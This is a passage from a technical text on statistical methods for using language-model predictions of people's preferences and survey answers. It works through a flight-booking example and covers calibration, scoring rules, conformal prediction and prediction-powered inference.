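Qiu and colleagues tried to teach models to do Bayesian updating. They trained three small models on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant recommended flights to simulated users. For comparison, they trained the same models on conversations in which every recommendation matched the user's true choice. The table shows how often each model predicted the user's choice after five rounds. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the Bayesian Assistant was right 81%.

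| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The assistant's guesses were better training data than the right answers, even though they were often wrong in early rounds. A likely reason is that the assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The true choice also depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so a model trained on it is partly learning to predict something it can't infer from the evidence.

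Tsvilodub and colleagues examined what these models had learned, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. After training on the Bayesian Assistant, the model made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on true choices. Chance agreement would be one third. These figures measure agreement with an ideal reasoner, which is itself sometimes wrong about the user, so they don't show how accurate the model is.

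When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. The Bayesian-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's, at 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the other model.

The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and used them to explicitly calculate each flight's expected utility, which is its average utility over the possible preferences. This raised agreement with the assistant from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model. The model trained on true choices therefore had information about the user that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

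It is less clear how far this kind of training generalises. Qiu and colleagues report that training on flight choices transferred to hotels and online shopping, which also involve choosing between products with several features. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) found no transfer between film recommendation, word guessing and working out hidden circuits, but these tasks have much less in common.

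Writing down intermediate estimates also helped in their film experiment. Llama 3.1 8B asked a simulated user ten questions and then recommended one of 40 films. It found the user's favourite 3% of the time before training and 9% after learning to copy a Bayesian program's questions and recommendations. When it also learned to write out the program's estimated weights and use them to score each film, it succeeded 35% of the time, close to the program's 41%. The version without written estimates had gathered useful answers but could not turn them into a good recommendation.

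The written estimates were averages with no measure of uncertainty, so "*w* = $120" could be the average of a posterior that runs from $115 to $125 or one that runs from $20 to $220. All the users in these training studies were simulated and had fixed weights, so the results do not show how well the models would predict Ana's preferences, which may not fit such a simple rule.

### Reordering the evidence

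The posterior in Ana's table would be the same if the analyst had entered her two choices in the opposite order, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The analyst can therefore test a language model without knowing Ana's true preferences, by shuffling the past choices in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes by more than it does between identical calls. The test applies only if the order carries no information. If Ana's tastes are changing, her recent choices should count for more, and the prompt should include the dates.

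When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds of flight choices, neither trained model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant changed significantly. The untrained model's agreement also stayed about the same, near chance, so this test cannot show that a model is using the evidence, and neither can a paraphrase test. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the average, so an analyst should compare the answers about each person.

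The researchers also replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. One random choice did not significantly change the trained models' agreement with the assistant, but three reduced it.

Untrained models often fail the order test. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. It also describes a second test, the martingale property, which requires the current probability to equal the average of the probabilities expected after the next piece of evidence. Ana's posterior passes this test. After her first choice, the probability that she prefers the direct flight was 0.66. She then had a 57% chance of taking the one-stop on the second trip, which would lower that probability to 0.50, and a 43% chance of taking the direct flight, which would raise it to 0.86. The weighted average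 is 0.66. According to the review, language models only partly pass this test.

### Why a model's answer is not a choice

Ana's bookings depend on her *w*, whereas the model's answer "Ana would take the direct flight" depends on the prompt, so it would be a mistake to update on the answer as if it were a booking. Suppose two travellers both fit Ana's description, but one has a *w* of $50 and the other $170. They will tend to book different flights, yet the model will give the same answers about both, apart from random variation.

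A model's answer therefore combines the evidence in the prompt with what the model has learned about people in general. This general knowledge can be useful, because the analyst may not know how much a missed connection usually affects someone's choices. But if 70% of travellers who fit the description in the prompt prefer the direct flight, the correct probability given that description is 0.70. Calling the model more times can't justify a higher probability, though evidence from another of Ana's bookings could.

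An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the prompt mentions that Ana once paid $80 extra for a direct flight, the model's answer already reflects that choice, so multiplying by the likelihood of the choice counts it again. To avoid this, the analyst can use the model's answer to set the prior and update only on choices that were not in the prompt, as Arcanjo and colleagues did with their survey respondents. Alternatively, the analyst can start from a prior that ignores the description and treat the model's answer as an observation with a measured error rate.

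### Adding wording, order and version

If the model's answer is an observation, it needs its own likelihood. For a stated number, the earlier equation for an answer can be written with the configuration's deviation split into its sources:

answer = *w* + *s* + wording + order + version + *e*

Here *s* is the error about Ana that all the configurations share, and *e* is the variation between identical calls. The analyst estimates the spread of each term from the variance components and from travellers whose preferences are known. The analyst also subtracts any average error across those travellers.

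Suppose the prior for *w* is a normal distribution with a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $40. One version of a model, asked with one wording, gives an average of $145 over 100 calls, with the order of the flights counterbalanced. The standard deviations are $40 for *s*, $12 for wording, $16 for version and $20 for a single call. The variance of the average answer around Ana's true *w* is then

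40² + 12² + 16² + 20²/100 = 2,004

The analyst weights the prior mean and the model's answer by the inverse of their variances. The answer gets a weight of 1,600 / (1,600 + 2,004), or 0.44, so the posterior mean is about $126. The posterior standard deviation is $30, and the probability that *w* is above $110 is 0.70.

If the analyst included only the variation between calls, the variance would be 4 instead of 2,004, and it would seem certain that Ana prefers the direct flight. Unlimited calls, wordings and versions would remove everything except *s*, but the probability would rise only to 0.73.

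When the readout is a choice of flight, the same terms can go into the log-odds of the answer "direct", along with a coefficient for how strongly the model's answers follow people's true preferences. If the coefficient is zero, the answers contain no information about *w* and the posterior should equal the prior.

### Ten identical answers

Suppose the analyst starts from even odds that Ana prefers the direct flight. A model correctly predicts the preferences of 70% of travellers who prefer the direct flight and 70% of those who don't, and it predicts that Ana prefers the direct one. This prediction has a probability of 0.70 if she does and 0.30 if she doesn't, so the analyst multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The posterior odds are 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 2.33/3.33, or 0.70.

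The analyst repeats the call nine more times and gets the same answer each time. If all ten answers were independent, the odds would be 2.33^10, or about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9998.

But suppose the model makes one judgement from Ana's description and every call returns it. The probability of ten "direct" answers is still 0.70 if she prefers the direct flight and 0.30 if she doesn't. The odds remain 2.33 to 1 and the posterior remains 0.70, because the other nine answers show only that the model is consistent.

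The 70% accuracy must also hold for each kind of traveller. A model that is right for 90% of travellers who prefer direct flights and 50% of those who prefer one-stops is also right 70% of the time if the groups are equally large. But when it answers "direct", this multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.50, and the posterior is 0.64.

### Estimating the dependence

A model's errors are usually partly shared across calls. The analyst can find out how much by running the same ten calls for other travellers whose choices are already known, without showing the model those choices.

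The simplest method treats all ten answers as one observation. Suppose the model answers "direct" all ten times for 60 of 100 travellers who took the direct flight in a similar situation, and for 24 of 100 who took the one-stop. Ten "direct" answers about Ana multiply the odds by 0.60/0.24, or 2.5, which gives a posterior of 0.71. With only 200 travellers, the 95% interval for this ratio gives posteriors from 0.63 to 0.79. The analyst doesn't need to assume anything about how errors in the ten answers are related, because the counts already reflect any correlation between them.

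This estimates how well the model predicts choices, which can differ from preferences because people sometimes choose against them. If the difference matters, the analyst can fit the choice likelihood and the model's error rates together.

With fewer travellers, the analyst can compare pairs of calls. If each call is wrong 30% of the time, two independent calls would both be wrong for 9% of travellers, and two calls with the same error would both be wrong for 30%. Suppose both are wrong for 27%. The correlation between errors is

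(0.27 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09) = 0.86

Ten calls are then equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.86), or 1.1, independent calls. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same value for thirty numerical estimates from one model. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.1 gives odds of about 2.5, or a posterior of about 0.72. This approximation is much closer to the truth than 0.9998.

The same method works for calls that differ in wording or model. Their errors will probably be less correlated, so ten answers from different models should count for more than ten from one. The travellers need to resemble Ana and face similar choices. The analyst has to repeat the process when the model version changes. Calibration tests can check whether the final probabilities match the frequencies of people's choices.

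### When to ask Ana

A posterior of 0.70 may be high enough to act on, or it may be better to ask Ana a question first, depending on how much a wrong choice would harm her and how much her answer would reveal.

Suppose the analyst starts from the last column of Ana's table, which also has even odds, and the model has not seen the two choices behind it. If the booking tool buys the direct flight and Ana's *w* is $50, she pays $110 to avoid a stop when avoiding it is worth only $50 to her, so she loses $60. If her *w* is $90, she loses $20. The probability-weighted average loss when she prefers the one-stop is $36. There is a 30% chance that she does, so buying the direct flight has an expected loss of about $11. Information about her preference could be worth at most that much for this trip.

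An analyst who treated the ten answers as independent would estimate the expected loss at less than one cent, and so would never ask the question that could have corrected this error. That is probably the error's most harmful effect.

A real answer is worth less than $11 because it would not be fully reliable. Suppose the tool asks, "Would you pay $110 extra to avoid a stop?" and Ana's answers are as erratic as her bookings. If she says yes, the tool buys the direct flight as planned. If she says no, the probability that she prefers the direct flight falls to about 0.50, and the tool should switch to the one-stop because her possible losses are slightly smaller with that flight. Averaged over both answers, the question is worth about $2, so the tool should ask it if the interruption would bother Ana less than losing $2. Without the model's answer, the question would have been worth $9.

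This calculation covers only one trip. Ana's answer would also improve predictions about later trips, so a tool she uses often should ask more readily, especially at the beginning.

OPEN and BED-LLM choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. It equals the current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the preferences were known. Entropy measures both uncertainties, and it is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

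Before the model's answer, the question about paying $110 has an entropy of 1 bit. If the analyst knew *w*, the entropy would still average 0.85 bits because Ana's answers are erratic, so the expected information gain is 0.15 bits. A question about whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat could also have an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing *w* would not help predict the answer, so the gain is zero. Choudhury and colleagues make the same point about asking film-goers for their favourite ice cream. A question about paying $300 to avoid a stop would also reveal little about *w*, because she would almost certainly say no.

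In the film experiment by Li and colleagues, a model trained to imitate a program that asked the most informative question found the user's favourite film 35% of the time, compared with 18% for a model trained to imitate one that asked questions at random.

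## Testing predicted preferences against people's answers

The reliability of a 0.70 posterior that Ana prefers the direct flight depends on the assumptions behind it. Ana's own booking can't test those assumptions, because either choice is consistent with a forecast of 0.70. Testing them requires many travellers whose choices are known to the analyst but left out of the prompt.

### Calibration

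Suppose the analyst forecasts a 0.70 probability that each of 50 travellers will choose the direct flight. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 35 travellers will choose it. With only 50 people, the 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way, so 31 or 39 would also be consistent with calibration.

Calibration alone is not enough. If 60% of travellers take the direct flight, a forecast of 0.60 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish Ana from anyone else.

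### Scoring two forecasts

A scoring rule rewards forecasts for being both calibrated and informative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the traveller takes the direct flight and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The table compares two forecasts for Ana.

| Forecast for "direct" | Score if she takes it | Score if she doesn't | Average if such travellers take it 70% of the time |
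|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

The bolder forecast does better if Ana takes the direct flight, but worse on average. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. It would average 0.42 for the forecast of 0.70 and 0.32 for the forecast of 0.95, so a forecaster would score better by exaggerating.

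Answers on a rating scale need a scoring rule that accounts for their order. The ranked probability score adds up the forecast probabilities from the bottom of the scale and compares the running total with the actual answer at each step. The result is divided by the number of steps. If someone answers 4 on a five-point scale, a forecast that puts all its probability on 5 gets a penalty of 0.25, and one that puts it all on 1 gets 0.75. With two options, the score equals the Brier score.

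### Two reference points

A score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The base-rate benchmark gives everyone the same forecast, which is how often other people chose each answer. If 60% of travellers take the direct flight, the benchmark's Brier score is 0.24.

Suppose a model gives 150 of 200 travellers a 0.90 probability of choosing the direct flight and gives the other 50 a probability of 0.10. In each group, 70% choose the option the model rated more likely. Always guessing "direct" would be right for only 60% of travellers, yet the model's Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 from a forecast of 0.60 for everyone. The model's forecasts contain useful information about the travellers but are too extreme. Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.30 for the same two groups would score 0.21.

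The other common reference is test–retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and a model correctly predicts 60% of their answers, researchers may divide 60% by 80% and report a normalised accuracy of 75%. This allows for questions that people answer inconsistently.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Ana answers "direct" 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "direct" will be right 80% of the time. Normalised accuracy can also look impressive on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, so the base-rate benchmark is still necessary.

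### Synthetic respondents that repeat themselves

Two audits using the same Lithuanian survey show how far the stability and accuracy of models' answers can diverge. In the survey, 263 employees answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement with work and job performance. The models had to answer as a particular person, as they do when predicting preferences, although the survey did not involve choices between options.

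The August 2026 audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, used 37 language models to generate answers for 100 of the employees. The prompts gave 11 details about each employee, such as age, role, sector and how much change their organisation was going through, but none of the employee's own answers.

The researchers sent 30 of the profiles to 31 models 20 times each. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between respondents rather than between repeats. The median ICC was 0.87, and 23 of the models had an ICC of at least 0.78, a published figure for people who answer twice.

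But a simple classifier distinguished the synthetic respondents from the real ones almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random synthetic respondent as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one, had a median of 0.99 and was never below 0.97. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier could not distinguish real respondents from those generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the answer frequencies and correlations in human data (AUC 0.39).

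The models' answers were too uniform. A typical employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a typical synthetic respondent, and the models avoided the ends of the scale. The researchers also used a regression to predict job performance from the other answers. It explained 28% of the variation among held-out employees when fitted to real people, but when fitted to synthetic respondents, it did worse on average than predicting the same performance for everyone.

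The audit also combined several measures of similarity to the human data into a score from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81, a copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The average of all 37 models' answers for each person scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed much of the variation between people.

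The models did reproduce some group differences. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. But with a third of employees in management, a difference of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

### Decision models

Decision models, a new kind of language model, return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing an answer. In *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 14 of these models the same 100 profiles and scored the probabilities against each person's own answers.

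Their benchmark was the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees. They also fitted a regression to those employees' profiles and answers, to see how much the profiles could help predict answers. The table shows the change in the ranked probability score relative to the benchmark.

| Forecast | Compared with other respondents' answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile | 1.0% better |
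| Decision models' probabilities | 6% to 55% worse (median 20%) |
| Equal probability for every answer | 42% worse |
| Decision models' probabilities, rounded to one answer | 48% to 105% worse |

Every decision model did worse than the benchmark, by more than chance would explain. The regression gained 1.0% (95% interval 0.1% to 1.8%), so the profiles contained little information about how a person would answer. A better model might extract more from them than a regression fitted to 163 people, but there is no sign that any of the decision models did.

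Most of the models' error came from misjudging the average employee. When the researchers used a model's average forecast as the prediction for every employee, the predictions were still 7% to 51% worse than the benchmark. One model answered most negatively worded statements as if they were positive. For "I usually resist new ideas", its average expected answer was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people.

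The models' predictions contained some information about individuals. For a typical question, the rank correlation between people's expected and actual answers was 0.10 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the regression. But the models exaggerated the differences between people, as the overconfident model did with the 200 travellers.

The choice of readout also affected how closely the sample resembled human answers. The best decision model's similarity score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when the researchers used its most probable answer instead of rounding its expected answer. Most of the gain came from the noisiest part of the score. An analyst who picks a readout after seeing the scores could easily mistake noise for an improvement.

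### Why stability is not accuracy

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also made forecasts from the August audit's repeated answers, which had produced the median ICC of 0.87. For example, if a model answered 4 in 18 of 20 repeats and 5 in the other two, the forecast was 90% for 4 and 10% for 5. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than those based on other respondents' answer frequencies, with a median of 57%.

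The forecasts were much too narrow. They were typically about as uncertain as an even choice between 1.4 answers, compared with 3.9 for the benchmark. For all 31 models, pooling the model's answers for everyone in the panel predicted each person better than its answers for that person alone.

A high ICC shows that a model's estimates are reliable, but not that they are valid. If a model always estimates Ana's *w* at $145 and another traveller's at $60, its ICC is 1, even if the true values are $90 and $120.

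The forecasting tests were exploratory and covered one small survey in one language. They do not rule out that language models could beat base rates, especially when the models have better evidence about a person.

### Newer releases

A newer model does not necessarily solve these problems. The October audit used the similarity score to compare the newest release in each of ten product lines with the latest release from the August audit. Eight of the newer releases scored lower, one scored the same and one scored higher. The five declines already mentioned were larger than sampling noise, but the one gain was not clearly larger.

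Claude Opus's score fell from 0.74 to 0.61 between versions 4.8 and 5.5, but the drop was only 0.02 without one noisy component, the estimated indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. The score for OpenAI's flagship line fell by 0.10 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with or without that component.

Three of the ten comparisons also involved a different size or tier of model. Among the rest, five of the six lines that changed got worse, which could plausibly be chance. The score measures how closely a whole sample resembles the human sample, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse predictions about Ana.

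Real people did not always score higher than the best models in this test. When the researchers used only the 100 employees as the reference, a second sample of 100 employees had an average similarity score of 0.79, while the best language model scored 0.84. With samples this small, we can't tell from the similarity score which of the best models is most like people.

### People missing from the sample

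A silicon sample can match the proportion of people who give each answer to every question, even if none of its simulated respondents resembles a real one. Suppose half of all travellers take direct flights with only hand luggage, and the other half take one-stop flights with checked bags. A sample in which half take direct flights with checked bags and half take one-stop flights with only hand luggage has the right proportions for both questions, but none of its travellers match a real one.

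*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* proposes a measure of this failure, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and finds the distance from each real respondent to the nearest synthetic one. The gap is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. Using the 95th percentile focuses the measure on the people the sample represents worst. A value of 1 means the synthetic sample covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage.

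The study computed the gap within demographic groups on two US surveys:

| Sample | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from human frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than drawing every answer independently, a method that ignores how one person's answers are related. The copula and the independent draws had an advantage because they used the real respondents' data. But adjusting the models' answers to match the human frequencies on each question reduced the gap only to between 1.13 and 1.23, still above the copula's.

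The off-support ratio reverses the comparison and measures how far synthetic respondents are from the nearest real one. Llama 3.3 70B had a ratio of only 0.72 on the World Values Survey, despite a coverage gap of 1.28. Its synthetic respondents resembled typical people but did not represent unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 1.21, so some of its synthetic respondents had combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the human sample.

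Generating more respondents reduced the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people, the three models in that test still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13. Neither measure shows whether the respondent built from Ana's description resembles Ana, because the nearest match can come from any description.

### Better evidence about each person

The Lithuanian profiles contained little information, so we can learn little from the audits about what models can do with an interview or a booking history. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents representing 1,052 Americans and compared the agents' accuracy on a social survey with how consistently people repeated their own answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that agents built from interviews came close to that consistency, while agents given only demographic details were less accurate.

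Later tests of digital twins built from people's earlier answers have been less encouraging. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on 17 decision tasks. Average accuracy was 67.8% to 72.0%, but the correlations between people's answers to an item and their twins' answers were mostly below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than a random baseline. A model can produce this pattern by predicting common answers for everyone.

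Some of the twins also answered with the model's knowledge instead of the person's. On a question about the number of African countries, three of the models gave the correct number, 54, for 93% to nearly 100% of people. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, five models predicted refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4%. A model could make the same mistake with Ana by comparing every fare and connection when she would overlook some.

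Relevant evidence did help when Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The full set of information about each person worked best, but the parts most relevant to personality worked almost as well. Demographic details alone did worse. For Ana, a few bookings where she chose between direct and one-stop flights would probably be more useful than hundreds of answers about politics.

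More text does not necessarily contain more relevant evidence. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, people's social media posts did not consistently improve predictions of their answers to personality questionnaires, and neither did longer extracts. The study used GPT-4 and other older models, but current models can't recover information that the posts don't contain either.

A model may also fail to find relevant evidence that is available. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 756 histories of conversations with simulated users whose preferences depended on the situation. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when working with one colleague and computational methods with another. The models had to infer which preference applied to a new request.

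Another language model judged the answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of the true preferences (recall), and 49% of the preferences it inferred were correct (precision). When Kim and colleagues gave it only the relevant conversations, recall rose to 85% and precision to 70%. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

These studies use different questions and scoring methods, so comparing their headline figures would be misleading. Comparisons within each study are more useful, and they suggest that accuracy depends heavily on whether the evidence is relevant to the question and whether the model uses it. An analyst should therefore test the model with the same kind of evidence they have about Ana. Good results from two-hour interviews would not justify confidence in a prediction based on her age and income.

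### Recalibrating on held-out people

If a model is informative but overconfident, the analyst can correct its probabilities using people whose choices are known. One method converts each probability to log-odds and fits

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The intercept *a* corrects a general tendency to favour one flight, and a slope *b* below 1 makes the forecasts less extreme. For the 200 travellers, *a* is 0 and *b* is about 0.39, which turns 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.10 into 0.30. The analyst should then score the corrected forecasts on different travellers, because a correction always looks better on the data used to fit it.

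Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead mixed each model's forecast with other respondents' answer frequencies. They chose the mixture for each person using the other 99 respondents, which gave the model a weight of 5% to 25%. The results ranged from 0.5% worse than the benchmark to 0.9% better. Recalibration corrected most of the forecasts' shortfall but could not add information they lacked.

Zhang and Ma found the same limit with personality questionnaires. Correcting the average error on each item almost eliminated the difference between people's and twins' average trait scores, but it barely changed the correlations between their answers. Forcing the twins' answers to follow the human distribution lowered those correlations.

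A correction for Ana assumes that the held-out travellers resemble her, face similar choices and have similar descriptions. It also assumes that the configuration, including the model version, is the same. Even then, the forecasts may be calibrated on average but too high for business travellers and too low for families.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a corrected probability. The set contains the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

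Suppose the analyst has 99 held-out travellers. For each one, the analyst calculates an error score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the flight the traveller chose. The analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 0.72, the set for Ana includes every flight with a probability of at least 0.28.

If the model gives the direct flight 0.80 and the one-stop 0.20, the set contains only the direct flight. If it gives them 0.65 and 0.35, the set contains both, which is a reason for the booking tool to ask Ana. A set with both flights always contains her choice, so an uninformative model can reach 90% coverage by returning many such sets. The analyst should report both the coverage and how often the set contains a single flight.

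The method works if Ana is exchangeable with the other travellers, meaning that the order in which the analyst drew the 100 people carries no information. Her score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the other 99.

The same method can give an interval for *w* if the error score is the absolute difference between the model's estimate and the traveller's actual *w*. If the 90th score is $70 and the model estimates Ana's *w* at $126, the interval runs from $56 to $196. Computing the scores requires a separate measurement of *w* for each held-out traveller, such as the price at which they switch flights, and any error in those measurements carries over to the interval.

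The 90% is an average over travellers and over possible held-out samples. With any one sample of 99, the long-run coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Coverage can also vary between groups. If 80% of travellers are on holiday and 20% are on business, coverage of 95% for holiday travellers and 70% for business travellers still averages 90%. The analyst can calculate a separate threshold for business travellers, but needs enough of them in the held-out sample.

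Exchangeability fails if Ana comes from a different population, if travellers' preferences have changed since the held-out travellers made their choices, or if the provider has updated the model. The analyst must also choose the configuration before looking at the held-out travellers' scores. If the analyst picks the configuration that gives the smallest sets for those 99 people and then uses the same people to set the threshold, coverage can fall below 90%.

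## Correcting population estimates with human answers

An airline deciding whether to open a direct route needs to know what share of its travellers would prefer the direct flight, rather than what Ana prefers. A silicon sample gives a cheap estimate of that share, but the usual interval around the estimate accounts only for variation between synthetic answers.

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 randomly chosen travellers prefer the direct flight. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 69.1% to 70.9%. If the true share is 59%, the interval excludes it, and adding more predictions would only make the interval narrower. The formula would be correct if the model's predictions came from the same distribution as people's answers, but the analyst doesn't know whether they do.

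An analyst can use human answers to other questions to decide how wide the interval around a population estimate should be, or use human answers to the same question to correct the estimate itself.

### Choosing how many synthetic answers to count

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) argue in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* that the number of synthetic answers should be chosen carefully. In their illustration, the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer synthetic answers, and so narrow with 18 or more that it excludes the true share.

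To choose the number, the analyst needs a set of similar questions that people have already answered. Suppose the airline has 200 of these from past surveys. For each one, the analyst generates synthetic answers from random customer profiles, takes the first *k*, and computes

synthetic share ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*C*/*k*)

where *p* is the synthetic share and *C* is a constant above 1 that widens the interval. Without *C*, the interval could never reach 95% coverage, because its width would allow only for sampling error while its centre was also in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues set *C* to 2 in their experiments, which makes this interval about 41% wider.

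The analyst then counts how many of the 200 human averages fall outside their intervals for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For 95% coverage, the analyst chooses the last *k* before the share of misses first exceeds 2.5%. The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are estimates too. When an interval misses the true average, the human average is about equally likely to be on either side of the truth. If it is on the side nearer the interval, it may fall inside the interval and hide the miss. The analyst can therefore expect to count at least half of the real misses.

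Suppose the intervals miss at most five human averages for every *k* up to 80, but miss six at *k* = 81. The analyst should then use 80 synthetic answers to the new question about direct flights. If 70% of them favour the direct flight, the interval runs from 56% to 84%. This is much wider than 69.1% to 70.9%, but it contains the true share.

The method works for any model, however poor, because a poor model gets a small *k* and a wide interval. It also works for quantities other than shares, such as the median amount that customers would pay for a product.

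If the human averages are equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the probability that the interval contains the true value is at least

1 − α − √(2/*m*)

where α is the target miss rate and *m* is the number of old questions. With 200 questions and a 5% target, this guarantees only 85%, and it would take 20,000 questions to guarantee 94%. In practice, coverage was better than this worst case. When Huang and colleagues tested the chosen number on held-out questions, the estimated miss rate was close to the target or below it for all eight models.

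### How many people a model is worth

The eight models answered 385 opinion questions from surveys of Americans and 412 maths questions from an educational website, playing people with profiles drawn from the real respondents. The researchers divided the chosen *k* by *C* to get the number of people whose answers would be as informative as the model's, since an interval from 116 answers, widened using *C* = 2, is about as wide as an unwidened interval from 58.

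GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. DeepSeek-V3 came second and GPT-3.5 Turbo third, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini. On the maths questions, no model's answers were more informative than those of about 20 pupils. None of these models is current, so the ranking matters less than how low the numbers are.

Huang and colleagues compare a model to a call centre with a fixed staff, drawn at random from the population. If 58 people work there, someone who calls 10,000 times will learn the staff's average opinion very precisely, but will have no better an estimate of the population's opinion than a survey of 58 people would give. The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a random sample, can have systematic errors.

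The figure of 58 also depends on the interval formula. The researchers used a formula that is valid for samples of any size and more cautious than the one above. Its intervals are wider and miss fewer human averages, so the analyst can count more synthetic answers. With 116 answers on the study's scale from −1 to 1, one term of the formula alone adds 0.36 to each side of the interval. With the usual formula, the figure for GPT-4o would probably have been far lower than 58 people.

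### When the new question is different

The guarantee assumes that the new question and the old ones are random draws from the same set. Huang and colleagues made their opinion questions fairly similar by keeping the 400 of 546 suitable questions whose text was closest to the average. They then removed 15 with faulty answer options. If the airline's 200 old questions are about meals and legroom, the chosen *k* may be much too large for a question about paying to avoid a stop. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues more generally that a model's success on some validation tasks is not enough evidence that it will succeed on related tasks.

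Even if the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over questions, just as it is an average over travellers in conformal prediction. The intervals could therefore be right for nearly all questions about meals but often wrong for questions about prices.

The analyst has to ask some people to check whether the new question is unusual. If the airline can afford to do that, it can use their answers to correct the estimate instead of only widening the interval.

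### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of model predictions with a small random sample of people whose true answers are known. For an average, their estimate is

model's average over everyone + average of (person's answer − model's prediction) in the small sample

Suppose the airline asks 200 other travellers, also chosen at random, and 58% prefer the direct flight. The analyst runs the model on the same 200 people, and it predicts 69%. The model is therefore 11 percentage points too high in this sample, and the corrected estimate is

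70% + (58% − 69%) = 59%

This is one point higher than the average of the people's own answers. The model predicts that people will prefer the direct flight slightly less often in the sample of 200 than among the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few travellers who prefer it.

Let *F* be the share the model would predict for the whole population and θ the true share. The first average has an expected value of *F*, and the second θ − *F*. Their sum is θ, so the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator.

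The two samples are independent, so their variances add. Writing *Y* for a person's answer and *f* for the model's prediction, with 1 for direct and 0 for one-stop, the variance of the estimate is

variance of (*Y* − *f*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*

where *n* is 200 and *N* is 10,000. The first term depends on how often the model and the person disagree. *Y* − *f* is 0 when they agree and either 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of its average, which is −0.11.

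If the model and the person disagree in 13% of cases, the standard error is

√((0.13 − 0.11²)/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.025

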